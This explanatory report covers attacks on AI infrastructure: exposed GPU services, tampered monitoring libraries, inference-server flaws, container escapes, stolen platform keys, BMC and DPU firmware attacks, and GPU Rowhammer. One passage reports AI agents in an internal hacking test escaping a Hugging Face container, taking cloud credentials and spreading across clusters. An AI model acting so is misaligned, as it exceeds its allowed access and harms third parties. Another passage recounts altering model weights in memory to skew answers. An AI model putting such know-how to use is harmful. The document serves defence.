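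Trend Micro found that several organisations had left Riva, Nvidia's software for speech recognition and synthetic speech, open in the cloud without a login. Strangers could use the GPUs and access keys behind it. Two flaws in Riva contributed to the exposure, so the organisations were not entirely to blame. Nvidia issued fixes for both in 2025.

Criminals have also attacked ComfyUI, a tool for building image-generation workflows. Censys' *Hackers Are Attempting to Turn ComfyUI Servers Into a Cryptomining Proxy Botnet* describes malware that removes rival miners and blocks about sixteen competing mining pools. The malware also sets each Nvidia GPU to accept only one program at a time, so the owner's model may be unable to start if the miner is already using the GPU.

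An open gateway can be worse than an open GPU because of the keys it holds. Wiz has seen attackers request the master key from a running LiteLLM gateway and probe which models the gateway could reach, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*. The key was in the program's memory, so the owner could not identify everything the attackers might have taken by searching the disk for exposed files. The article recommends reviewing every credential and service that a compromised gateway could reach.

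### False readings from busy GPUs

Cryptocurrency mining is usually easy to notice because a GPU that should be idle runs hot and at full load. In October 2026, intruders in a case labelled REF3364, which also involved Ray, hid their mining by replacing an Nvidia library on the victim's machine with a version that reported busy GPUs as idle.

Monitoring tools don't measure a GPU directly. The chip passes its readings to the driver, a library reads them from the driver, and the monitoring tool reads them from the library. Someone who controls the library can change the numbers while the chip and the driver work normally. Every dashboard and alarm that relies on that library then gets the same false readings, so comparing two of them won't reveal the change.

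An operator needs a measurement that doesn't rely on the server's software, and power draw is a good candidate. Eight H100s at their rated 700 watts draw 5.6 kilowatts, far more than they would at rest, and a meter in the rack would record the difference. The operator could also compare the library's hash with the official one, preferably from a clean system that the intruder can't tamper with. Slow jobs are another clue, because a scheduler may keep sending work to GPUs that appear free, where it has to compete with the miner.

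### Copied code and flawed inference servers

Requiring a login to use an inference server doesn't protect the connections between its processes, which may run on several machines. Several projects handled the messages on these connections with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and a function that uses pickle to unpack whatever arrives. Unpacking a malicious pickle message can run the sender's code, just as loading a malicious model file can run an attacker's code.

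Oligo first found this pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. It then found nearly the same code in other inference projects and named the problem ShadowMQ. Developers had copied working code from one project to another, in one case with a comment at the top of the file naming the source. The copies had no formal link to the original, so Meta's fix didn't reach them. A bill of materials would not have revealed the copies, because it lists components and not pasted lines.

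| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a format that holds only data |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Fixed in version 0.18.2 |
| vLLM | Left its old engine unfixed and made a new, unaffected engine the default |
| Modular's Max Server | Fixed |
| SGLang | Fixed incompletely |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Not fixed |

The vLLM maintainers argued that the flaw affected only an old engine running across several machines, and that fixing it would require invasive changes. They advised anyone still using that setup to keep the machines on a secure network. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves the flaw in place, so an intruder who takes over the main machine can take over the rest.

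Oligo showed that the ShadowMQ flaws were exploitable but did not catch anyone exploiting them. An attacker must first reach the internal connection. Still, the same type of mistake keeps recurring. Eventus Security lists another unsafe unpacking flaw in TensorRT-LLM, CVE-2025-33255, this time in a component that coordinates processes. It affects versions before 1.2.1.

In August 2025, Wiz disclosed three flaws in Triton, another Nvidia inference server, that together let an outsider take over the server without logging in. Triton's Python component keeps data in a private area of memory, and an error message could reveal that area's name. Triton also let users share memory with the server by giving a name, but it didn't check whether the name belonged to a private area. An attacker could therefore use the revealed name to read and change data that only Triton should have handled.

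Each of the three mistakes in Triton looks minor by itself, but together they could have exposed the model's weights and users' prompts, and let an attacker alter the model's answers. Wiz's attack was a demonstration by researchers. Nvidia fixed all three mistakes in release 25.07.

### What separates one cloud customer from another

Cloud companies often run programs from different customers on the same hardware. Containers keep these programs apart with little overhead, but all the containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in the kernel, or in a privileged program that sets up containers, can let an intruder escape from a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a hypervisor separates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware. An intruder then also has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, which usually has fewer points of attack.

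A container can't use a GPU unless something gives it access to the device and the driver's files. Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides this access while preparing the container. It runs with administrator rights on the host machine, even when a stranger built the container.

In 2024, researchers at Wiz found that a malicious container could trick Nvidia's Container Toolkit into giving it access to the host's files. The toolkit checked a location before using it, and the container could change what was there in between. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben Sasson and Riancho, 2025) shows the attack going from a container at the cloud company DigitalOcean to the node, the machine that runs the containers. Ben Sasson and Riancho worked with the security teams of Nvidia, DigitalOcean and Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, to fix the problems they found.

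Nvidia fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-0132, in version 1.16.2 of the toolkit. That fix was incomplete, so Nvidia released another in version 1.17.4. Wiz then found a separate way to escape a container, CVE-2025-23266, in which a malicious container could make a privileged part of the toolkit load the attacker's code. Nvidia fixed that in version 1.17.8. An operator that installed only the first fix would have remained exposed to both later problems.

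An escape typically gives the attacker an administrator's control of the node. The attacker can then read the files and memory of the other containers, including model weights, prompts and access keys. If the node belongs to a single customer, the escape doesn't immediately expose anyone else. But nodes also hold credentials for the scheduler, and if these have broad permissions, the attacker may be able to reach other machines.

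Hugging Face had a similar breach in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was running in an internal test of hacking ability used a malicious dataset to take over a data-processing container. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, the agents then worked towards control of the node and the cluster, collected cloud credentials and moved into other clusters. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. The only customer content it found they had accessed was in five datasets of solutions to hacking challenges, so the damage was much smaller than their access might have allowed.

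Ben Sasson and Riancho conclude that containers should not be the only barrier. They recommend virtual machines or hardened containers such as gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a program and the host's kernel. It can slow some programs down, so cloud companies have a reason to leave it out. Customers usually can't tell from inside a container which kind of separation they have, so they may need to ask the provider. Separation also depends on network rules, because a virtual machine does little to protect a service that accepts commands from anything else on its network.

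### Monitoring pages open to anyone

Nvidia's DCGM Exporter reads data from a server's GPUs and publishes it on a web page for monitoring systems to collect. The page lists each GPU's exact model, identification number, load, temperature, power use and errors. In four scans between March and May 2026, the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers that let anyone on the internet view this page without a password, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026).

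The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and reported over 12,000 GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million. That averages roughly $8,300 per GPU, across both consumer graphics cards and top data-centre models such as the B300. The United States had 5,274 of the GPUs, Romania 2,054 and China 1,967.

Reading the page helps an attacker plan, though it doesn't give them access to the server. A rival or a foreign intelligence service that checked the page regularly could probably tell when a large training run started, how many GPUs it used on that machine and whether the run was having trouble.

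Lava also looked at Node Exporter, a general monitoring tool for servers, and found 12,096 hosts publishing details of the high-speed network adapters that clusters use, including firmware versions. One page listed the server's model, its operating system and the version of its start-up firmware. An attacker could look up known flaws in those versions without first probing the machine.

About a quarter of the exposed DCGM Exporter hosts also exposed pages for diagnosing the exporter itself. Enough simultaneous requests to these pages could use up the exporter's memory and crash it. Lava reproduced the problem with Nvidia's official, unmodified container, after first assuming that operators had misconfigured the software. Nvidia rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, at 8.2 out of 10 and published it on 28 July 2026. The official description, in *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) from Spain's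 cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, also lists information disclosure as a possible effect.

A crash would leave the operator unable to see the state of the GPUs. It is less clear whether it would also stop the model. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* stresses that possibility, and Lava says the strain on memory and processors could slow other work on the same host, especially if each program's resource use isn't strictly limited. This is a risk rather than a reported outage. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) recorded no known exploitation on the day of publication.

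Help Net Security advises upgrading to version 4.8.2 or later, where the diagnostic pages are off by default. *NIXPKGS-2026-2306*, a tracker entry for the Linux distribution NixOS, lists the affected versions as 0.0 to 4.8.2, but it's unclear whether that includes 4.8.2 itself. Operators can check whether the diagnostic pages are off to be sure. Upgrading doesn't hide the ordinary readings, so the exporter also needs a private address or a firewall.

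It can be unclear whether the cloud company or its customer is responsible for that exposure. The largest group of exposed machines was at the GPU cloud Voltage Park, with 71 DCGM Exporter hosts and 672 Node Exporter hosts. Voltage Park replied that customers had set up all of the DCGM Exporter hosts and most of the Node Exporter hosts, and its security team contacted those customers. Lava's technology chief, Yakir Kadkoda, thinks that new GPU clouds are growing faster than they can secure their systems and that customers often don't know what they are exposing.

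AMD's equivalent tool had a flaw, CVE-2026-0481, that could let an outsider change a GPU's settings without logging in, which is more serious than reading them. AMD says the flaw affects only the version packaged for Debian Linux, and that firewalls in modern data centres greatly reduce the practical risk. The firewall argument calls for caution because Lava found thousands of expensive GPUs with no firewall blocking the page, although it scanned for Nvidia's tool and not AMD's.

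### October 2026: keys stolen from AI platforms

Many developers use a platform to build and host their AI applications instead of running their own clusters. They give the platform the keys to their other accounts, and it usually stores these keys as environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. The platform can encrypt the keys in storage, but the program needs them in readable form, so some part of the platform must be able to decrypt them.

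Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). The public reports describe attackers searching environment variables, especially for keys to AI models.

Nvidia's Brev, which gives developers access to GPU machines in the cloud, was one of the 14. Nvidia told affected customers about unauthorised activity between 4 and 20 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys*. The attackers may have obtained the SSH keys that Brev had set up for logging in to remote machines. Depending on a key's permissions, its holder could have taken control of a customer's virtual machine. Nvidia replaced the keys, updated the machines and said it had found no evidence of misuse. It did not disclose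 how the attackers got in, or whether they had reached customers' data or running programs.

Other platforms gave different accounts. Fireworks AI, which detected its incident on 6 October, said someone had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs in a limited number of accounts. It found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. Railway said the attackers may have obtained encrypted variables and, in some cases, their decrypted contents. It suspended deployments while it investigated, which effectively froze customers' websites and applications, as UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports. Zeabur said it would close because of its incident.

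Wiz traced how keys stolen from two companies were used. In both cases, someone tested the key within 30 minutes of the theft with a single request from a home internet address. One key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, probably to check that it still worked. On the fourth day, the thieves used it to make about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Amazon's Bedrock, a service that sells access to AI models. After a week, what looked like a group reselling access began using the other key, and a single address made about 1.7 million calls in 13 hours. At list prices, the use of both keys cost more than $100,000 in total.

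Because of the delay, an owner who replaced the first key within three days would have avoided nearly all of the cost, but the owner would have had to hear about the theft or notice a handful of odd requests. A spending limit would have helped even without a warning. The calls cost at least four cents each on average, so at the first thief's pace, a $200 daily limit would have cut off the key after about eleven minutes, if Amazon's service enforced it.

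It is still unclear who was behind the incidents. Wiz found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp all reported signs of a swarm of automated agents, but different attackers can use similar tools. OpenCode, a coding tool whose users reported unauthorised charges, in at least one case over $1,000, called its breach a distillation attack, an attempt to train one model on another's answers. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) notes that the company hadn't disclosed how the attackers got in. Either distillation or resale would explain a huge volume of requests, so the volume alone isn't enough to establish which it was.

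Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, suggested that keys stolen from Fireworks had helped attackers reach the code editor Cursor, whose store then distributed a malicious extension. He called this account preliminary, and neither Fireworks nor Cursor has confirmed the link. Cursor said the extension could have affected at most 5,000 users. There are also unconfirmed reports of an attack on another platform, RunPod, and of $371,000 in cryptocurrency stolen through keys kept at Railway.

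Northflank, which Wiz alerted on 30 October, told customers to treat every environment variable as compromised. Menow's *Des clés API d'IA utilisées sans autorisation* explains that deleting a key from the platform isn't enough, because the company that issued it will accept it until the owner revokes it there. Northflank also opened its audit logs to customers on free accounts so they could look for suspicious activity. Its investigation was still open on 4 November, but thieves may hold on to keys for much longer. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026), which covers the first half of the year, reports that other groups were using stolen credentials months after the original theft.

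## Can an attacker control a server beneath its operating system?

A server contains several smaller computers besides its main processor, and some of them can change what the main processor runs. An attacker who controls one of those may be able to read or alter everything on the server without breaking into its operating system. Criminals have done this to ordinary servers. For AI servers, the evidence so far comes from researchers' demonstrations and from surveys of machines left open to attack.

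### The other computers in a server

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on a server's main board that data-centre staff use to manage the server remotely. It has its own processor, memory, storage chip, operating system and user accounts. It starts as soon as the server has electricity, before the main processor does, and keeps running when the server is off. HD Moore, co-founder of the security company runZero, lists in *Lights Out* (2026) what a single login to a BMC can provide, including access to the server's keyboard and screen, its power switch, its firmware updates and the disk it starts from.

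The boot firmware is the first software that the main processor runs. It prepares the memory and devices, then finds and starts the operating system. If a protection called Secure Boot is on, the firmware starts only software with an approved signature. A BMC can often change the firmware's settings, including whether Secure Boot is on.

A data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own operating system, handles jobs such as encryption and firewall rules in place of the main processor. Nvidia, which makes the BlueField DPU, promotes this separation as a security benefit because the card can keep enforcing its rules after an intruder takes over the server. But the server also needs protection from the card. Nvidia's documentation describes a BlueField-3 mode in which the card's own operating system doesn't start and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. This mode gives up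 the security features but leaves an attacker one fewer operating system to take over.

After a break-in, an administrator usually erases the server's disk and reinstalls the operating system. This doesn't remove malware from the BMC, which has its own storage chip that the installer never touches. The same is true of malware in the DPU or the boot firmware. Even updating the BMC's firmware may not remove the malware, since the BMC itself carries out the update and reports the result. iLOBleed, malware that researchers found in HPE's iLO 4 controllers in 2021, faked firmware updates and stayed on the chip. Rewriting the chip with separate equipment or replacing the board is more reliable.

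This is a particular problem for cloud companies that rent out whole physical servers, known as bare-metal servers. The customer has administrator rights on the machine, and on many servers an administrator can manage the BMC through an internal link without a password. A malicious customer could put an implant in the BMC, return the server and spy on the next customer. In 2019 Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for hardware and firmware, found flaws that made this possible and named the attack Cloudborne.

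Moore says bare-metal providers now disable the internal link, but that link isn't the only route to the BMC. OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) disclosed a flaw in Ironic, open-source software for setting up bare-metal servers. The flaw let a user with permission to set up a server also send commands to its BMC.

### How a device can read and change memory

A fast network card may receive billions of bytes a second. If the main processor had to copy each byte into memory, it would have little time for anything else. Direct memory access (DMA) lets the card write directly to memory, as Eclypsium's *DMA Attacks A Walk Down Memory Lane* (2020) explains. The driver sets aside an area of memory and gives the card its address. The card writes incoming data there and signals when it has finished.

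Without further protection, a malicious card could ignore the address it received and write elsewhere, for example over part of the operating system. It could also read passwords or a user's conversation with a model. The operating system takes no part in the transfer, so security software running on it would not detect it.

The IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of memory a device may reach by DMA. It keeps a table for each device, listing the areas that the device may use. When a card tries to read or write an address, the IOMMU checks the card's table and blocks the request if the address isn't in a listed area. The card in the example could still deliver network data to its own area, but it couldn't overwrite the operating system.

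The IOMMU protects a server only if it is turned on, and boot firmware often leaves it off by default, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Pen Test Partners, a security company, warns that altered firmware in a network card could use DMA while the server is starting, so the IOMMU needs to be working before the operating system loads. The IOMMU's tables can also allow too much access. Moore found that when a hypervisor opens a virtual machine's memory to devices, the BMC may be able to reach it too.

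Some BMCs can use DMA. In 2019, researchers trying to help the owner of a server locked by the destructive malware NotPetya used an HPE controller to read the server's memory and recover the encryption keys. An intruder could use the same access to steal keys. Moore found this harder on newer Supermicro servers, because an attacker has to change several protections and restart the machine, and the IOMMU can block the attempt.

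### How many controllers are open to strangers

Many BMCs accept commands through version 2.0 of the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), a protocol from 2004. Because of a serious design flaw in the protocol, when someone starts to log in, the BMC sends them a hash calculated from the account's password before they have proved they know it. An attacker can save the hash and test guesses on their own computers until one matches. The BMC receives only one request, so locking the account after several wrong guesses doesn't help.

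The flaw, CVE-2013-4786, has no patch because any BMC that follows the standard must behave this way. The US government warned about IPMI in 2013 in CISA's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*. Two surveys in 2026 show how many controllers are still open to the internet.

The security company Lava found 36,872 IPMI services on 6 May 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. More than 14,000 were in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). About two-thirds of all the services, or 24,650, gave out a password hash, and Lava matched roughly a third of these hashes to common or weak passwords. BTW Media (2026) points out that Lava counted addresses at one moment, not servers or customers.

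Lava also tested two Supermicro servers at an American company that rents out GPUs and allows such tests. Both still had their factory passwords of ten random capital letters. About 141 trillion combinations are possible, but Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* reports that eight GPUs could try them all in about an hour. Lava recovered the passwords without logging in, and the rental company closed the exposure. Supermicro said it would consider longer passwords for future hardware. HPE, whose factory passwords are shorter, sent only an automated reply, according to Techzine.

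Moore's survey for runZero covered more kinds of device. He gathered 170,869 addresses from Shodan that looked like remote-management equipment and scanned each one to identify it. Of these, 126,151 answered, including 83,659 BMCs and 27,796 probable honeypots. He also ran the same checks on 130,448 devices inside the networks of runZero's customers. Those customers aren't a random sample of companies, but their networks include controllers that no internet scan can reach.

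Known flaws would have let an attacker into 2% of the internet devices without a password. The flaws that Moore discovered raised that share to 23%, and raised the share in the customers' networks from 8% to 29%. Network World's report on Moore's talk at the DEF CON conference gives slightly different figures, with rises from 8% to 21% on the internet and from 12% to about a third on internal networks.

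TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* has another set of totals. The table shows what each survey counted.

| Survey | What it counted | Total | Weak devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, in The Hacker News | Internet addresses with IPMI | 36,872 | 24,650 gave out a password hash |
| Moore, one internet scan | All remote-management devices, plus honeypots | 126,151, of which 40,634 answered IPMI | 24,129 gave out a password hash |
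| Moore, overall internet count | The same kinds of device | 125,430, of which 50,945 answered IPMI | 28,785 open without a password |
| Moore, customers' networks | Almost entirely BMCs | 130,448, of which 72,996 answered IPMI | 38,119 open without a password |
| TechRadar, internet | BMCs | 86,000 | 54% had at least one of the flaws |
| TechRadar, customers' networks | BMCs | Over 120,000 | 29% had a critical flaw |

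Lava found fewer IPMI devices than Moore, probably because it relied on Shodan, while Network World says Moore also sent IPMI probes across the whole IPv4 internet. But in every count, between 23,000 and 25,000 internet devices gave out a hash. TechRadar's 54% is higher than Moore's 23%, probably because it includes flaws that require a login to exploit.

Moore kept the honeypots in his internet total but didn't test them for flaws. Without them, about 29% of the internet devices would be open without a password, roughly the same as inside companies. The two groups differed more in how many devices gave out a password hash. Among devices that answered IPMI, 85% in customers' networks did so, compared with 59% in the internet scan. Companies may protect a BMC less carefully if they believe no outsider can reach it.

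When a BMC is exposed to the internet, it is often by accident. Many servers have a single network port that the BMC shares with the main system. If the BMC loses its settings, it may request an address from whatever network it is plugged into and become reachable from outside.

### The new flaws and the state of the fixes

Moore confirmed 123 flaws in products from 31 vendors and rated 23 of them high or critical. An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of them. But he also found four ways to get into three vendors' products without a password, and some of these then led to control of the server itself.

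runZero (2026) lists the affected products as OpenBMC, Supermicro IPMI, HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC, AMI MegaRAC, Raritan, H3C HDM and Fujitsu. OpenBMC is open-source firmware that Supermicro, Intel, Google and Nvidia's BlueField all use, so a flaw in it can reach all of their products. One flaw in its login process makes the controller accept a default key in place of the user's password.

When Moore presented his findings in the summer, most of the flaws were unpatched, and runZero was withholding the details while vendors worked on fixes. On 15 September, the runZero post *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) disclosed the OpenBMC flaws that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges. Publication helps operators find vulnerable machines but also helps attackers, and a server stays vulnerable until its maker adapts a fix and its owner installs it.

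Finding such flaws may be getting easier. Moore used AI models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in a month. The models also produced many false leads, and Moore recorded 396 failed experiments. He tested some findings on nine physical servers rather than relying only on the models' output. Other researchers could use the same approach, and so could attackers.

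Two more flaws from 2026 show that the problem extends beyond Moore's list. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* describes a critical flaw in Cisco's management controller that could let an outsider change an administrator's password without logging in. CoreWeave, which rents out cloud GPUs, found the other flaw in Supermicro's controllers. Exploiting it required an administrator's login, and ZeroPath reports that Supermicro has released updates.

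### What has happened in the field

Criminals have attacked BMCs for years. Moore's history of the subject includes JungleSec, ransomware that infected servers through their BMCs in 2018. iLOBleed, malware in use since about 2020, could wipe a server's disks on command. Lava found a ransom note demanding 0.3 bitcoin on the login page of one HPE controller. Someone had clearly reached the controller, but Lava couldn't confirm that they had encrypted any data.

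In March 2025, Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* presents the disclosure as the third part of a series on AMI's controllers. The firmware is in millions of devices, and SecurityWeek names Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose products use it.

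On 25 June 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. According to Cyber Security News (2026), it was the first flaw in a baseboard management controller (BMC) to be listed there. The listing is good evidence that at least one attacker has used the flaw, but it doesn't establish that attacks are common or that anyone has used it against an AI company.

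The flaw is in Redfish, the newer protocol that many vendors recommend instead of IPMI. Switching to Redfish helps because it doesn't have IPMI's design flaw, which exposes password hashes. But Moore found Redfish on about twice as many internet devices as IPMI, and also found five flaws in it. They range from one that an attacker needs an administrator's login to exploit to one that requires no login.

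### From the controller to the server

A BMC flaw is more serious if the intruder can go on to control the server. In research that Moore dates to 2023, Nvidia's security team tested whether this was possible with AMI firmware that is common in data centres and runs on some of Nvidia's systems. The team's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits.

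The team worked from a copy of the firmware, without its source code. One flaw let an attacker run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also lacked several common protections that make such flaws harder to exploit, and it stored encrypted passwords next to the keys that decrypt them.

Once the team controlled the BMC, it used the remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started, and gained access to the operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that server, but the team also showed that it could turn Secure Boot off by writing to the chip that stores the boot firmware's settings. So a server can check every part of its operating system and still be vulnerable if the BMC can disable the check.

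AMI patched the flaws, and Nvidia published its own notices so customers could act. The research is unusually good evidence because Nvidia had no obvious interest in exaggerating weaknesses in equipment it sells. However, it was a laboratory test, and a well-run data centre would make the first step of the attack harder by keeping BMCs off the internet.

An attacker who controls a server's BMC can also interrupt AI training, since switching off one server can halt a whole run. An attacker who reached many BMCs could do this repeatedly with the ordinary power command.

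### Changing a model's answers from a network card

In *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, presented at CanSecWest 2026, Lyakhov (of Eclypsium) and Michael attacked Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU. They bypassed the card's secure boot and installed what they call the first known DPU bootkit, which is malware that loads before the operating system. They then used DMA to attack the server from the card.

In October 2026, Eclypsium showed that an attacker could use access like this to change a language model's answers. In one test, the researchers altered the model's weights so it gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. Scripps News, which carried CNN's report, says the attack took less than a minute and the user would see no sign of it.

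If an attacker alters a model in memory, a hash check of the file on disk won't reveal the change. Direct memory access (DMA) also lets the attacker write chosen values, whereas attacks that disturb memory cells can only flip certain bits. The change lasts only until the server reloads the model, but an implant in the data processing unit (DPU) could repeat it after each reload.

The attacker generally has to be on a network with access to a DPU or BMC, and the server's operator must have left some protections off. Eclypsium says the method isn't specific to Nvidia's hardware, and that countries such as China, Russia and the US could use it against a chosen target. The demonstration is evidence that the attack is possible, but not that any country has tried it.

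Nvidia replied that it "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agrees that protections exist, but says their effect depends on how operators set them up. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many operators have the right settings, and no survey has measured this. The scans by Lava and Moore counted reachable BMCs but could not detect whether the servers behind them had an IOMMU turned on.

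Two outside experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and considered them credible. Joe FitzPatrick, who teaches hardware security, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other DMA attacks. Dominic Rizzo of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology called the method "a pretty general attack path on modern infrastructure" and agreed with Eclypsium that solutions have to start deeper in the system.

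Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells tools that check the hardware and firmware of AI data centres. It also has ties to Nvidia, whose start-up programme it joined in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). It doesn't appear to have published a technical report on the October demonstration. Without one, other researchers can't easily check which protections were off, how the team found the right weights in memory, or whether the altered model still answered other questions normally. An attacker would probably need the model to answer them normally, since users would notice if it became worse at everything.

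### What each defence stops

A separate management network keeps BMCs away from the internet and from office computers. Staff reach it through a VPN or a closely guarded machine. This would have protected the BMCs in Lava's survey, even those with weak passwords. It gives less protection against an intruder who is already an administrator on one of the servers, who may be able to cross the internal link to that server's BMC and attack the other BMCs on the management network. Moore therefore recommends disabling the internal link and, where possible, giving each BMC its own section of the network. He also advises against letting the BMC share a port with the server.

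Unique passwords limit the damage from the IPMI flaw if they are long and random. Moore found 694 HPE controllers still using their factory passwords at 84 organisations, though only six of the controllers were on the public internet. At least 269 had the final firmware version for their model, so firmware updates hadn't solved the problem.

Signed firmware is meant to stop an attacker from installing an altered version, because the device checks the manufacturer's signature first, but that check can have flaws. heise online's *Attackers can embed backdoors on servers with Supermicro boards* reports that researchers at Binarly, which sells firmware security products, got around a patch for Supermicro's BMCs and found another flaw. Supermicro issued updates, but in January 2026 Binarly announced two more flaws that let attackers install malicious firmware.

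An attacker may also find something that the signature doesn't cover. In one vendor's BMCs, Moore could hide code in an unsigned backup of the settings, and the code survived a reset. Signing doesn't remove flaws from genuine firmware either. Nvidia's team exploited AMI's firmware as the manufacturer had supplied it.

A hardware root of trust is a small component with code and a key that an attacker can't easily change. Each time the device starts, it checks the first piece of firmware, which checks the next, and so on until the operating system starts. This can catch an implant that someone wrote directly to the storage chip, which a check during updates would miss. It can't catch an attacker who breaks in after startup and keeps the malicious code only in memory. The BlueField-3 bootkit also shows that one faulty check can undermine those that follow. The hardware can report its measurements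 of the firmware to someone outside the server, which is called attestation.

If an operator sets it up properly, the IOMMU stops a compromised device, such as a malicious DPU, from rewriting a model in memory that the device has no permission to use. Researchers have bypassed it through flaws in Nvidia's GPU drivers, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

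The IOMMU also cannot stop a BMC from turning the server off or starting it from another disk. Because a BMC can often change the boot firmware's settings, an intruder might use it to disable the IOMMU at the next restart. After every restart, an operator should therefore confirm that the IOMMU is active before loading a model.

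## Can disturbing GPU memory corrupt a model or take over a machine?

Researchers have done both on some Nvidia workstation cards, using programs with no special permissions to ruin image-recognition models and to gain full control of the server that holds the card. The evidence comes from their tests, not from attacks in the field, and mostly concerns cards with GDDR memory. There is much less evidence that these attacks work on HBM, the memory used in the large data-centre accelerators that run most leading AI models.

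The technique is called Rowhammer. The attacker only has to run a program on the GPU and doesn't need control of any device in the server, unlike in the attack on a model through a network card.

### How reading one row can change another

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The cells form rows, the rows form banks, and the chip has to open a whole row to read any part of it. Opening a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it, so some of their charge leaks away. This is normally harmless because the chip regularly refreshes every row, which restores its charge. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) measured a full refresh about every 23 milliseconds on Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory.

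In a Rowhammer attack, a program opens the same row thousands of times between two refreshes, until a cell in a neighbouring row loses enough charge to flip from 1 to 0 or 0 to 1. The weakest cell the team found on the A6000 flipped after about 12,300 openings. The program never writes to the row it changes and may not have permission to read it, so memory permissions don't prevent the change.

Researchers discovered Rowhammer more than a decade ago in the memory of ordinary processors. The attack has become easier as memory cells have shrunk. In laboratory tests that Lin and colleagues cite, the number of times a row had to be opened to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4.

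Memory makers responded by adding a tracker to the chip. It looks for rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But the tracker has room for only a few rows, so an attacker can open decoy rows to fill it and make it miss the rows used in the attack.

GPU memory was harder to attack than an ordinary processor's. It takes about four times as long to respond, which makes it harder to open a row enough times before the next refresh. Nvidia also doesn't publish how a program's memory addresses map to rows in the chip. GPUHammer worked out the layout from small differences in timing, and made up for the slow memory by sending requests from many parts of the GPU at once.

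Error-correcting code (ECC), a separate defence, adds extra bits to the data so that the card can repair or detect flipped bits. ECC is optional on the A6000, and GPUHammer left it off.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the fraction. The exponent sets the number's scale as a power of two, and the fraction sets where the number falls between that power and the next.

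For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01110, which is 14 in decimal. The format subtracts 15 from this, so the value is 2 to the power of −1, or 0.5. If the first exponent bit flips, the exponent becomes 11110, or 30, and the value becomes 2 to the power of 15, or 32,768. The table shows how flipping other bits changes 0.5.

| Bit flipped | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
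| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

A model multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. If one weight is tens of thousands of times too large, its product dominates the sum, and the error passes to every later layer. Changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.5005 barely affects a sum with thousands of other terms.

Most flips do little, because ten of the sixteen bits belong to the fraction and only one is the top exponent bit. The direction of the flip also matters, since a given cell usually flips only one way. Almost all weights are between −2 and 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit can make a weight enormous, but only if the cell can flip from 0 to 1.

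GPUHammer tested four banks of the A6000 for 30 hours each and found eight flips. It tried four of them on five image-recognition models. Two of the four landed on the top exponent bit and two on fraction bits. One of the exponent flips cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing would achieve with the test's 1,000 categories. A fraction flip cut it only to 80.24%.

The 0.08% is the worst result from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. The attacker couldn't choose a particular weight, so they moved the model to a different place in memory for each attempt and hit a different weight. On average across the five models, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of the original accuracy.

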